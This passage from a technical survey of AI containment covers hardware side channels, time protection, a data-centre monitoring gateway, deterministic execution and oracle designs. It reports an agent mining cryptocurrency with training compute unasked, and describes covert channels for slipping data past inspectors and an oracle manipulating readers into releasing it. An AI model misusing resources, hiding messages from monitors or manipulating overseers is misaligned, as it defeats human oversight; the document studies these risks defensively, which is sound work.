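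This is good evidence that the agent's own actions caused the traffic. The developers state that no task prompt had asked for these actions and that the tasks did not require them. The evidence about motive is much weaker. The paper calls the events "instrumental side effects" of training the agent to use tools, but Ward and colleagues' test is meant to separate instrumental effects from side effects. Mining took computing power away from training, and nothing in the developers' account shows how it could have helped the agent complete a task or earn a higher reward. The case therefore documents unauthorised use of resources, but not that the agent acquired them to do better at its task.

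Some of the limits described above would also have failed to stop the mining. A quota on the whole training job would not have caught it, because the processors already belonged to the job. A quota that allowed the agent's own sandbox no graphics processors could have stopped it, if the agent could not get out of the sandbox. The developers' main remedy was further training on tasks with hidden security traps, with examples of how to complete them safely. This may make such behaviour rarer, but it does not limit the resources the agent can use.

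## Leaks through timing, hardware and physics

A program can stay within its budget, make no forbidden request and still affect an observer. Suppose the proof search shares a rented server with another customer's program and calls the operating system only to return its answer. The search still takes time, fills the server's caches and draws power in ways that can depend on what it is computing. Rules about files and network connections do not cover these effects. Some defences come with proofs, but each proof assumes hardware behaviour that the manufacturer may never have documented.

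### What a running program leaves behind

*Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) gives examples of small programs that leak secrets through their running time. One waits either one second or 100 seconds, depending on a secret, and returns the same answer either way. No change to the hardware could reasonably hide that difference. Another program, which multiplies its input by a secret, leaks on processors with a shortcut for multiplying by zero but may be safe on others, so reading the program is not enough to tell whether it leaks.

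Caches are small, fast memories that hold recently used data. Reading from a cache takes a few processor cycles, while reading from main memory can take hundreds. When two programs share a cache, one program's data can push out the other's, which slows the other program's reads. The slowdown can reveal which block of memory a program used, though not which byte within it, on a machine that caches memory in 32-byte blocks. Processors also keep records of recent activity to predict what a program will do next, and these records affect speed in a similar way.

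A program can change memory it has no permission to write. In many memory chips, accessing one row of cells often enough can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. On a chip with this defect, Rushby's theorem about memory permissions does not apply, even if the operating system's permission tables are correct.

A computer also gives off radio waves, magnetic fields, heat and sound, and its power use varies with its work. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), surveys how much information researchers have sent through such channels. The table gives some of the measured rates.

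| Channel | Sender | Setting | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | Ordinary memory chips | Point-blank range | 300,000 |
| Radio | Ordinary memory chips | Through 15 cm of concrete | 100,000 |
| Power line | Software alone | Not stated | 1,000 |
| Magnetic field | Software alone | 1.5 m, through a Faraday cage | 40 |
| Sound in air | Purpose-built transmitter | 6 m | 180,000 |
| Vibration | Purpose-built transmitter | Through 63.5 mm of steel | 17,370,000 |

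The first four rows matter most for the proof search because the sender needs no special equipment, though somebody still has to place a receiver nearby. All the figures are for senders trying to communicate. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) treats a deliberate sender as the worst case, so a defence that stops one should also stop accidental leaks through the same channel.

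### Circuits that relied on stray effects

Two sets of experiments show that a search can come to depend on physical effects without anyone or anything planning it. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used an evolutionary search to configure a reprogrammable chip to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The search started with 50 random configurations of 1,800 bits each. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played both tones and scored how much the average output voltage differed between them. The next generation consisted of the best configuration and altered combinations of the high scorers.

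The circuit could use only a 10-by-10 block of the chip's cells, with no clock and no external timing components. Many people thought the task was impossible because each cell passes on a signal in a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every tenth of a millisecond or every millisecond. After about 4,100 generations, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

Thompson then fixed the outputs of as many cells as he could without changing the circuit's behaviour. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of these had no connected path through which they could affect the output. Fixing one of them severely degraded the circuit, although the value it computed was not routed anywhere. Thompson suggested that such cells might affect their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. The circuit worked perfectly over the 10 °C range used during the search but made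 errors at higher and lower temperatures. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and another 100 generations of search restored perfect performance.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search for circuits of ten transistors that would oscillate at 25 kHz. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably, apparently because they picked up and amplified radio signals from nearby computers. They used the tracks on the printed circuit board as an aerial. The scoring rule rewarded a strong output even if it was only noise, and the radio signals were steady enough to pass a two-millisecond test.

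Other circuits relied on the laboratory's equipment. Some worked only while plugged into an oscilloscope, which gave current a path to ground. Others stopped oscillating when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

These searches had no model of radio waves or soldering irons, so by Ward and colleagues' test they did not intend to use them. But the influence of Thompson's unconnected cells was more than a by-product like heat, because the circuit performed worse without it. Selection keeps whatever raises the score, so it can produce effects that look instrumental. A certifier therefore cannot rule out such effects just by showing that a search does no planning.

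The experiments provide less evidence about action on the environment. The coupling between Thompson's cells stayed inside the chip, and the radio signals and the soldering iron affected the circuits, not the other way round. Both searches also scored candidates by physical measurement. Bird and Layzell argue that a search in simulation can exploit only the interactions the programmer included. A proof search that scores steps by the rules of logic is similarly restricted, but one that favoured whatever ran fastest on the real server would have more opportunity to exploit the server's quirks.

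### Code whose timing does not depend on secrets

Attacks on cryptographic software led programmers to develop constant-time programming, which aims to keep secrets out of a program's timing. Reineke lists three rules that people long considered sufficient:

1. The program does not choose between branches according to a secret.
2. It does not use a secret to decide which memory address to access.
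3. It does not give a secret to an instruction whose running time depends on its operands.

A tool called CT-Verif checks rules like these with the two-copy method for noninterference. It tries to prove that two copies of a program that differ only in their secrets take the same branches and access the same addresses. The rules suit ciphers, which perform much the same steps for every key. But they would severely restrict the proof search if its intermediate results counted as secret, as would the type system that bans loops with confidential conditions.

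The rules also work only if they cover everything in the processor that can leak. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, showed that for many modern processors they do not. To save time, a processor predicts which branch a program will take and starts on it before the condition is known. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work may leave traces in the cache. So even if a program correctly checks that a request falls inside a table, the processor may briefly read data outside the table that the program's logic never uses, and leak it by leaving a trace that depends on its value.

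### Contracts between hardware and software

A processor's manual normally describes the result of each instruction but not everything the instruction's timing can reveal. A hardware-software contract adds this information, so programmers don't have to study the processor's internal design. *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (2020) introduced the approach for processors that execute instructions speculatively.

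Reineke explains it with a simple processor. Its division unit takes 32 cycles, unless the divisor is 0 or 1, when it takes one cycle. A contract for this processor might read "every division reveals its divisor". Running a program under the contract produces a list of everything revealed, called the contract trace. If LC(s) is the contract trace from starting state s, and ATK(s) is everything the attacker observes on the real processor, the processor satisfies the contract if, for any two starting states s and t with the same caches and other hidden state,

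LC(s) = LC(t) implies ATK(s) = ATK(t).

This means the attacker never learns more than the contract lists as leaked. The example contract meets this condition but lists more than the timing reveals, which is only whether the divisor is 0 or 1. A contract that listed only the number being divided would fail, because dividing the same number by 0 and by 42 would produce the same contract trace but take different times.

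The programmer has to show that secrets never change the contract trace. For example, a program that always divides by 7 has the same trace whatever number it divides. If the processor satisfies the contract, secrets don't change the attacker's observations either, so the program satisfies noninterference on the real hardware. One group can therefore verify the program and another the processor.

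Researchers have proved that several simple open-source processors satisfy contracts of this kind. For one of them, Ibex, a proof also covers power draw. These proofs need the processor's full design, so undocumented parts are a problem only if the manufactured chip differs from it. Outside researchers cannot write such proofs for most commercial processors because the designs are secret. Reineke thinks these processors are probably too complex for current methods even if the manufacturers attempt the proofs themselves.

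The alternative is to test real chips. A tool called Revizor looks for pairs of inputs that should be indistinguishable under a contract but leave different traces on the chip. This approach found previously unknown speculative leaks in Intel and AMD processors, but it cannot show that none remain.

Arm and Intel now offer a processor mode in which they promise that certain instructions take the same time whatever data they process. According to Reineke, these promises do not exclude timing differences caused by speculative execution, and nobody has yet worked out how to express them exactly as contracts.

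### Sandboxes that hold during speculation

Speculative execution threatens sandboxes too, because the processor may briefly run past the check that keeps a program inside its own memory. *A Turning Point for Verified Spectre Sandboxing* (Cauligi, Guarnieri and colleagues, 2022) points out that researchers had formally checked very few of the defences against this.

The framework defines three kinds of attacker. The weakest can see only which addresses the program brings into the data cache. A stronger one can also see which branches the program takes. The strongest can see every value the program loads from memory. The framework represents the processor's guesses with an abstract function, so a proof does not need the details of any particular chip's predictor.

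They applied the framework to Swivel, a system that compiles programs to run in sandboxes. One version of Swivel prevents speculative leaks through the data cache but not through the choice of branches, so it is secure only against the weakest attacker. Such a proof does not cover undocumented hardware that leaves another kind of trace, because the attacker in the model cannot observe that trace.

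### Time protection

An operating system can also stop programs from finding each other's traces. *Time Protection* (2018) proposed this as a counterpart to memory protection and implemented it in a version of the seL4 kernel. If the speed of shared hardware depends on recent activity, the operating system must either divide that hardware between programs or reset it to a fixed state before another program uses it.

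Suppose the proof search and another customer's program take turns on one processor core. When the search's turn ends, the kernel resets the caches and predictors inside the core. The reset takes longer if the search has changed more data, so the kernel waits until a fixed time before starting the other program. Emptying the larger caches outside the core at every switch would slow the machine too much, so the kernel instead assigns memory in a way that confines each program's data to its own part of those caches.

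*Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) argued that time protection could be proved for hardware that satisfies a stated contract. It proposed treating timing leaks as leaks through storage, because each one depends on what some piece of hardware has stored. Buckley and colleagues found this harder than expected, because the order in which a program accesses memory also matters. Nobody can predict the exact order, since processors rearrange instructions and manufacturers deliberately leave such details unspecified.

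They solved this by tracking every address the kernel might access and proving the result for all possible sequences of accesses to those addresses. The theorem assumes that the kernel already keeps one partition's secrets from the others, touches only the running partition's memory, and switches partitions correctly. Under these assumptions, no secrets reach the caches, predictors or clock readings that another partition can observe. The proof does not depend on how a cache decides what to discard, so it holds despite a lot of undocumented behaviour.

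The guarantee assumes that the reset clears everything inside the core and that the division of the outer caches works. A hidden predictor that survived the reset would break the guarantee, and software cannot reset a component if the processor provides no way to do so. Earlier tests had found state that software could not reset in the branch predictors and prefetchers of mainstream x86 and Arm processors. Other researchers added a suitable reset instruction to an open-source processor. The instruction closed every known timing channel between programs on that processor and required 0.4% more silicon.

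Buckley and colleagues' model covers a single core running one program at a time. It leaves out the connections that several cores share, the memory controller, and physical traces such as power use and radio emissions. By 2023 they had proved the theorem for a separate model but had not finished connecting it to seL4's existing proofs. Time protection also does not hide how long the search takes. They regard such leaks as the program's responsibility, and a caller could prevent this one by always releasing the answer at a fixed time.

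### How slow is slow enough?

When a channel cannot be closed, an evaluator may set a limit on its rate. The best-known limits come from the US Defense Department's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria of 1985, often called the Orange Book. Its section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classifies rates above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. Rates below one bit per second are acceptable in most settings. The section also recommends that systems be able, where possible, to record the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

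The guideline presents these numbers as a compromise between security and the system's speed. The formal requirements depend on the system's class. According to Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, class B1 has no limits on covert channels, and B2 limits only storage channels. Limits on timing channels apply from B3 upwards. The highest class, A1, has the same rate limits as B3 but requires formal methods for finding channels.

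Proctor and Neumann rejected the compromise for most systems because security officers care whether a secret gets out as well as how fast. One of their example channels is so noisy that it carries a millionth of a usable bit per second, but it would still deliver the answer to a yes-or-no question in about twelve days. Another carries one bit about every 17 minutes, and each bit has a 25% chance of being wrong. By repeating the answer, a sender can make the receiver 99% sure of it in around five hours.

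They accepted slow leaks in some cases, such as when battlefield information would stop being secret before it could get out. Otherwise they wanted designs without covert channels, in which separate computers each handle one level of secrecy and the shared disks and network equipment keep the levels apart.

### MIRI's case for tolerating kilobits

MIRI's proposal accepts much higher leak rates because it is meant for a different situation, a possible international agreement on AI in which inspectors monitor the cables of a data centre owned by a party they do not trust. The owner might hide transmitters in the servers to get around the monitoring. MIRI argues that inspectors can tolerate leaks of a few kilobits per second and that this makes the defences much cheaper.

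The main example is the theft of a model with 70 billion weights, each stored in one byte, for a total of 560 billion bits. Sending them at 5,000 bits per second takes about three and a half years. MIRI also considers low rates useless for the usual ways of training one model across several sites, and nearly useless for secretly sharing the work of running a model.

The limit rests on the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the most information a noisy channel can carry:

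C = B log₂(1 + S/N),

where C is the rate in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. To hold a band one gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits per second, the signal must be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Inspectors can weaken the signal with metal enclosures and filters, and they can raise the noise with jammers. Sensors and surprise inspections make it risky to use a strong transmitter.

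MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight server racks, or roughly 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price. This excludes guards and inspections. The estimates come from three weeks of research, and MIRI expects governments would want to build and attack a prototype first. The argument assumes that the owner will cheat only if the chance of getting caught is small.

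The tolerated rate, 5,000 bits per second, is 50 times the rate that the Orange Book called high. It is enough to send a 256-bit encryption key in about a twentieth of a second and a yes-or-no answer in a fifth of a millisecond. If the proof search ran in such a data centre, the limit would prevent it from copying out a large model in any reasonable time, but not from revealing whether a theorem is provable or sending a short proof. Schroeder de Witt's point about strategic senders also applies here.

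### A gateway for a data centre

MIRI's defences are meant to leave the monitored cables as the only useful way for data to get out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway for those cables. The data centre's owner has to show an inspector that it is running only declared work, without revealing business secrets.

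The gateway computes a hash of the contents of the traffic in both directions, a short fingerprint that in practice nobody can match with different data. The owner keeps the data. The inspector receives only the hashes and notes when each one arrives. The inspector can later pick a hash and require the owner to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would rerun the declared computation and check that it produces the same output.

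Hashing the contents does not stop someone from hiding a message in the way the traffic is sent, so the gateway also removes several such channels:

- It replaces freely chosen numbers in packet headers with random ones and sets padding to zero. The owner and inspector generate the random numbers jointly, so neither can use them to send a message.
- It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most of the information in their timing.
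- It retransmits the signal, so nobody can hide data in unmonitored properties of the light in the cable.

The two sides do not have to trust the same processor. Passive optical splitters give the owner a copy of everything that goes to the inspector, and each side can check the other's equipment without interfering with it.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much information could still leak. If the gateway released packets every 10 milliseconds, the owner could send up to 19 bits per batch, or about 1,900 bits per second, by varying the number of packets in each batch. The order of packets from different connections could carry far more. Fixing the number and order of packets would remove most of both leaks. The owner could also fake hardware failures partway through answers. At normal failure rates for 200,000 processors, the owner could send about 1,000 bits a day by choosing where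 the answers stop.

By far the largest leak is in the text that the AI models produce. Because of tiny rounding differences, rerunning a model does not always give the same words, so a checker has to accept small deviations. Within that margin, the owner can hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or piece of a word). At full capacity, a data centre with 200,000 processors could leak 40 million bits per second this way, enough to send MIRI's 70-billion-weight model in under four hours. Software that makes models' output exactly repeatable would shrink this leak, and some already exists.

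The design is untested and assumes that the owner has no other way to communicate with the machines. Cankaya and colleagues think trying to stop every leaked bit is probably futile. They are most concerned about a secret computation inside the data centre whose result fits in a very short message. Inspectors would have to catch such a computation by checking how the processors are used. The gateway also does not limit incoming hidden messages, because users' requests can contain almost anything.

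## What a computation can learn about its surroundings

A certificate also has to cover the information a computation receives from its surroundings. In *Side-channels* (2022), David A. Dalrymple argues that incoming information is much easier to stop than outgoing leaks.

Somebody outside a computer can study any physical trace it leaves, but a program inside has only the values that enter its calculation. Suppose that the program is a deterministic function f, which means that its input alone fixes its result, and that the machine computes f correctly. Then

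run(x, e) = f(x)

for every input x and every state e of the surroundings. The proof search would return the same result for the same theorem on a busy server in Frankfurt and on an idle one in Ohio. Its intermediate steps would be the same too, so no part of its memory could hold a fact about the server that the input did not supply. In the terms used for noninterference, World can affect Box only through the question it asks.

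Davidad allows one exception. The program can infer that whoever is running it has at least a certain amount of computing power. He doubts even this, because they might have found a way to skip or fake the steps that require a lot of computation.

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, had already proposed that developers should be able to read an AI system's operation as "a series of pure, deterministic function calls". They wanted all randomness to come from an explicit seed, so that developers could rerun a suspicious episode and get the same behaviour. They also describe how this might fail, using the example of a system trained to play Super Mario Brothers. The system finds bugs that let it run its own code inside the simulated games console. It then finds a flaw in the simulator, reaches the server, and discovers the internet and other games of Mario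 with low scores. Davidad's argument covers running code inside the simulated console, which is still part of the game. It does not cover exploiting the flaw in the simulator, because the simulator then stops computing the game and does something else.

### Careful inputs and careful execution

Davidad's first condition is that the inputs should be just as likely in a universe where octopus-like minds made of organosilicon built the AI and atoms obeyed the Bohr model, an early and incorrect theory. The second is that the program runs on error-correcting memory, without a clock, network, randomness or any other source of nondeterminism. He argues that developers who meet both conditions can prevent an AI built for a specific task from learning any particular facts about human psychology, virology or biochemistry.

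His main example is self-play in Go, in which a program such as AlphaZero learns only from games against itself. The rules of Go contain nothing about people or chemistry. He suggests this is one reason many people feel that even an arbitrarily strong AlphaZero would not kill them. A simulator of Newtonian physics with randomly shaped objects would be more useful to engineers but somewhat riskier. Large collections of web text fail the first condition completely.

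A proof search that receives only axioms and a theorem can learn almost as little about its surroundings as the computation in the Go example, although the choice of theorem reveals a little about the people who chose it. A search guided by a language model can learn much more about its surroundings.

### Objections about the machine

One commenter replied that deterministic code can still reveal the machine's design. Numbers that overflow at a certain size suggest a 32-bit or 64-bit computer. If eight processor cores each add up an eighth of a list, the rounding errors in the total reflect that division. Davidad answered that binary numbers are a natural choice for any engineer, and noted that computer makers gave up the decimal words of early machines such as ENIAC. The commenter pointed out that the usual standard for fractional numbers also includes many smaller choices, each revealing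 a few bits of information. Neither could say how many bits an attacker would need.

If the function's definition specifies the arithmetic, every machine that follows it gives the same numbers, though the program can still learn about the conventions of whoever wrote the definition. If each machine rounds in its own way, the numbers also carry information about the machine. *Quantamination* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which researchers reliably identified the hardware and software behind a model's output from small numerical differences.

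β-redex, in *All of β-redex's Comments + Replies*, raised speculative execution, which has let sandboxed code read data belonging to its host. Davidad replied that such attacks need a clock or something that can serve as one. He was confident that they would be impossible in a sandbox that offered no nondeterministic operations at all. Smart contracts already run in such sandboxes, because every computer on the network has to reach the same result.

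A reply under *Side-channels* called this argument "a bit circular", since a program with no nondeterminism obviously cannot learn anything from it. The reply added that any nondeterminism left in the hardware might act as a crude timer, perhaps including memory errors that the program's own activity causes. The circularity does not make the argument wrong, but someone still has to show that a real processor, including its undocumented parts, computes the function and nothing else.

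The commenters also doubted that massively parallel hardware could be deterministic. Davidad answered that parallel programs can exchange data in a fixed order if some processors sometimes wait for others, and that large training runs mostly do this already. He expected no noticeable loss of speed.

### Counting memory errors

Cosmic rays and worn-out parts can change a bit in memory, and the program then computes something other than f. Davidad cited a US government study that found between 0.2 and 20 faults per billion device-hours. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, takes about 1 to 3 million device-hours by his estimate. Multiplying the two low figures and the two high figures gives

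0.2 × 10⁻⁹ × 1,000,000 = 0.0002 and 20 × 10⁻⁹ × 3,000,000 = 0.06

expected faults in the whole run. He concluded that the program would probably get no information this way.

Error rates and estimates of training time may count different things as a "device". *Memory Errors in Modern Systems* (Sridharan, DeBardeleben and colleagues, 2015), a study of two supercomputers at US national laboratories, also reports a figure of 20, for the highest rate of undetected errors under ordinary error correction. Its devices are single memory chips, with 36 on each module, whereas estimates of training time usually count processors. If each processor used 36 chips, the expected number of faults would be between about 0.007 and 2.

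The type of error correction makes a larger difference. In a correction to an earlier study of a newer generation of memory, Beigi, Cao and colleagues (2024) report 72 and 96 faults per billion chip-hours for two manufacturers. Ordinary correction can repair only one wrong bit in a word, so it would fail on about 17 and 23 of those faults, respectively. A stronger code called chipkill, which can repair any error confined to one chip, would repair the errors from all of them.

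Some published rates look far worse because they count errors instead of faults, and one faulty part can cause many errors. *Understanding Memory Failures on a Petascale Arm System* (Ferreira, Levy and colleagues) reports 4.37 million corrected errors on one supercomputer in about eight months. One fault caused more than 91,000 of them. Error correction repairs these errors before the program uses the data, so they do not change the result. *DRAM Errors in the Wild*, a study of a large fleet of ordinary servers, also counts errors and reports 25,000 to 70,000 per billion device-hours for each megabit of memory.

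The program would learn very little even from an uncorrected error. Davidad points out that the affected bits are about as random as bits can be and contain no information about life on Earth. A program that noticed the error could infer that it was running on imperfect physical hardware. Another commenter worried that a single exploitable bug would be enough, however rare such errors are. *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* (2022), a follow-up post by another writer, puts the chance of learning through side channels at zero if developers choose the data carefully. This goes further than davidad, who accepts that no engineered system is completely free of faults.

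### Answers that depend on other people's questions

Language models are a good test of how close ordinary practice comes to deterministic execution. If the operator turns off random sampling, a model always picks the most probable next token, so the same question should always get the same answer. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked a large open model about Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

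The differences come from rounding, which can make a total depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 has no effect either. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

The order of the additions changes because servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the software divides up each sum differently for small and large batches. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would give the same answers. But a user can't control the other requests, so the answer can depend on how busy the server is. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because parallel processors finish at unpredictable times, but when Thinking Machines repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, every result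 was identical to the last bit.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how far the differences spread by running 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches, with 512 tokens in each answer. The two answers to a request typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some pairs agreed throughout. After the first difference, most pairs diverged almost at once, because a model bases each new token on the ones before it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of graphics processors also changes the answers, most of all in models that reason at length.

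In davidad's equation, this means the result depends on e, so nobody could certify such a system as a function of its input alone. These experiments do not show that a model can detect from its own rounding how busy its server is, let alone use that information.

### The price of a repeatable answer

One solution is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines' answers were identical. On a smaller model, however, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some optimization. In another system, Gond and colleagues measured a 24% to 36% loss of throughput on large batches. In a live test, one request that needed a repeatable answer slowed all 11 requests in its batch, and the total rate fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. So davidad's expectation of no noticeable loss of performance has not held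 for serving language models this way, although he was writing mainly about training.

LLM-42 avoids most of the slowdown by generating tokens the fast way and then checking them in a batch of fixed size. If the check gives a different token, the system goes back to that point and continues from there. In the same live test, it produced 911 tokens per second.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, keep the fast software and control the size of the batches instead. Their system processes each prompt alone, then generates answers in batches that it always pads to the same size. They state the guarantee as an equation. Let Y be the answer to prompt x with random seed s, when the other requests are C, the request's position in the batch is p and the order of arrival is a. Then

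Y(x, s; C, p, a) = Y(x, s; C′, p′, a′)

for any other requests C′, position p′ and order a′. This is a noninterference property, with the other users as the party that must have no influence.

The proof is by induction on tokens. The prompt runs alone, so the model's state after reading it is the same in both cases. If the state is the same before a later step, the fixed batch size ensures that the software adds numbers in the same order, so the next token and state are also the same. The proof assumes that the software gives the same result at every position in a fixed-size batch, and that one request's data never enters another's calculation. The guarantee does not cover changes to the hardware, software version, number format or division of the model among processors.

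CoRun's throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of the batch-independent software, which could reduce normal throughput by up to 74%. CoRun works badly when few requests are active, because most of each batch is padding. Zhao and colleagues also tested the guarantee on 32 prompts for each of three models and found no differences in the answers. But these answers were at most eight tokens long, and Thinking Machines' answers first differed at token 103, so the proof is much better evidence than the test.

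### When the contents leak too

Batch size reveals only how many requests a server is handling. In some configurations, an answer also depends on what the other requests contain. To save time, many systems round a model's intermediate numbers to a small set of levels, and some choose the spacing of the levels from the largest and smallest values in the whole batch. One user's extreme value then changes the rounding for everyone in the batch. Foerster and colleagues showed that an attacker who shares a batch with one other user can recover 99.6% to 100% of that user's tokens. At least four popular frameworks choose the spacing this way by default or as an option. Choosing it separately for each token removes the leak.

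Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, found a similar leak in some models that send each token to only a few of their many subnetworks. They considered it essentially impossible for one user's data to affect another's output in dense models, which use the whole network for every token. Foerster and colleagues' attack doesn't need such routing, so that conclusion about dense models no longer holds for every configuration.

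A program can check for this kind of influence. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler and colleagues (2025) ran an automatic checker on 1,680 models. It proved that 361 had no leakage between requests in a batch and found leakage in 269. They traced the leakage to an operation that chooses its rounding levels in this way.

### What ignorance prevents

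A process that cannot detect where it is running has less to base a targeted action on. It cannot wait until the operators have left, or choose an attack to suit the hypervisor version, unless its input reveals this information. It also cannot behave well only during tests if the tests use the same inputs as real work. Deterministic execution also allows others to rerun the computation and compare the results.

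Carefully chosen inputs can hide the details of a particular server from a program, and they can also rule out some intentions. Under Ward and colleagues' test for intention, a program that represents only Go positions cannot intend to take over another customer's memory, because it has no representation of memory or customers.

But some effects require no information about the surroundings. A deterministic search still draws power and slows other programs on the same machine, and its pattern of memory use could flip bits on any chip with the Rowhammer defect. Its answer also influences whoever reads it, and davidad accepts that such effects could be hard to avoid or even to notice.

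For a language model, the larger problem is that its training data already describes the world. The weights are part of the function f, so davidad's equation can hold exactly even for a model that has learned from web text about data centres, operating systems, safety tests and the people who run them. Such a model can infer without a side channel that it is probably running on a server and that a person will probably read its answer. Deterministic execution hides only details such as the time, the load and the type of processor, and a tool that returns today's date or a web page can supply many of those as ordinary input.

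## Oracle designs and the answer as an influence

Even if the proof search leaks nothing, uses only its own processors and has no information except the axioms and the theorem, the mathematician will still read its answer and act on it. An oracle AI, which only answers questions, also has this influence, because an answer that influenced nobody would be useless.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined the idea in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) and found that even such a narrow system presents considerable challenges. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, quote their warning that an advanced oracle could manipulate its reader by offering a world without poverty or disease, so an unselfish reader is no safer than a greedy one. It could also guess each person's weaknesses and exploit rivalries between institutions.

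Sarma and Hay list several proposed controls. Three of them do not change what a reader does with an answer: physically containing the oracle, keeping it away from machinery, and running it in a simulated world where its developers can observe it. Two other proposals limit the answers themselves. Allowing only "yes" or "no" restricts how much each answer can convey, and resetting the oracle after every question is meant to stop it from manipulating somebody gradually over many answers.

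Nobody knows how easily a capable system could manipulate people in this way. In informal role-playing games, a person playing an oracle tried to persuade a supervisor to release it, and succeeded surprisingly often. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, mention these games but do not rely on them. They assume the worst case, in which at least one possible answer, e, would eventually lead people to release the oracle and so give it the highest possible reward. A capable oracle that maximises its reward will then choose e, however well its machine is isolated. One of their two designs makes e worthless to the oracle, and the other removes e from its options.

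### An answer that counts only if nobody reads it

Switching the oracle off before anybody reads its answer would make e worthless, but the oracle would then have no reason to give a good answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle can earn a reward only on the rare occasions when nobody reads the answer. On most questions, it gets a reward of zero and its episode ends, so it can collect no more reward, before people see the answer. On the rest, which are chosen at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, which they call an erasure. An automatic scorer then sets the reward by comparing the answer with the real outcome once that is known.

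Let F be the quantity the question asks about and o the oracle's answer. If I is 1 when an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, the reward is

R = I × S(F, o).

S is a proper scoring rule, which means the oracle gets the best average score by answering with its expected value of F. One such rule is S(F, o) = −(F − o)². The oracle therefore does best by giving the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads the answer.

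Suppose the mathematician asks how many papers will cite a new theorem next year, and the system erases one answer in 100. If nobody reads the forecast, there is a 70% chance of 10 citations and a 30% chance of 20, so the expected number is 13.

| Answer | Average score if erased | Reward if read | Average reward overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −30 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 13 | −21 | 0 | −0.21 |
| 20 | −70 | 0 | −0.70 |

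The best answer is 13. Suppose also that a forecast of 20 would excite the mathematician so much that the oracle would get a larger computer. Under this rule, the oracle gains nothing from the larger computer, because its episode ends before the mathematician reads the forecast.

This argument depends on several assumptions. The oracle must not be able to manipulate the automatic scorer or affect which answers the system erases. The question must be precise enough to score, and somebody must measure the outcome after an erasure. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, for instance, doctors have to test the treatment even though nobody has seen the oracle's answer.

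The design also requires that no one respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle might predict that this will happen, and would then predict a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. Its own answer could then depend on the second answer's influence, which the design is supposed to exclude.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small neural network that learned to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company earned between 0 and 25 if nobody saw its prediction. If people saw it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if people saw a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. The experiment confirms that the network learns to predict what would happen if nobody saw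 its answer, so its published forecasts were wrong whenever publishing them changed the profits. It does not test whether the design prevents manipulation, because such a simple network was not capable of it.

### A short list of answers

The low-bandwidth oracle's answers are always read, but the oracle has to choose them from a list L that contains nothing dangerous. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". The designers could also estimate the length of the shortest harmful message and put every shorter message on the list.

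Armstrong and O'Rourke's example is a list of companies, with the question of whose shares will do best over the next week. If |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the final rank of the one the oracle chose, the reward is

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1).

With five companies, the oracle scores 1 for choosing the best, 0.75 for the second best, and so on down to 0 for the worst. Its answer carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. The oracle might prefer an answer that led to its release, but no such answer is available.

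The oracle must maximize only the reward for its current answer. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are safe individually but together form a harmful message. Several oracles could also produce such a message together. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, and a question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before starting the second oracle. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle might supply half of a harmful message, because both would gain more from release than from a correct answer.

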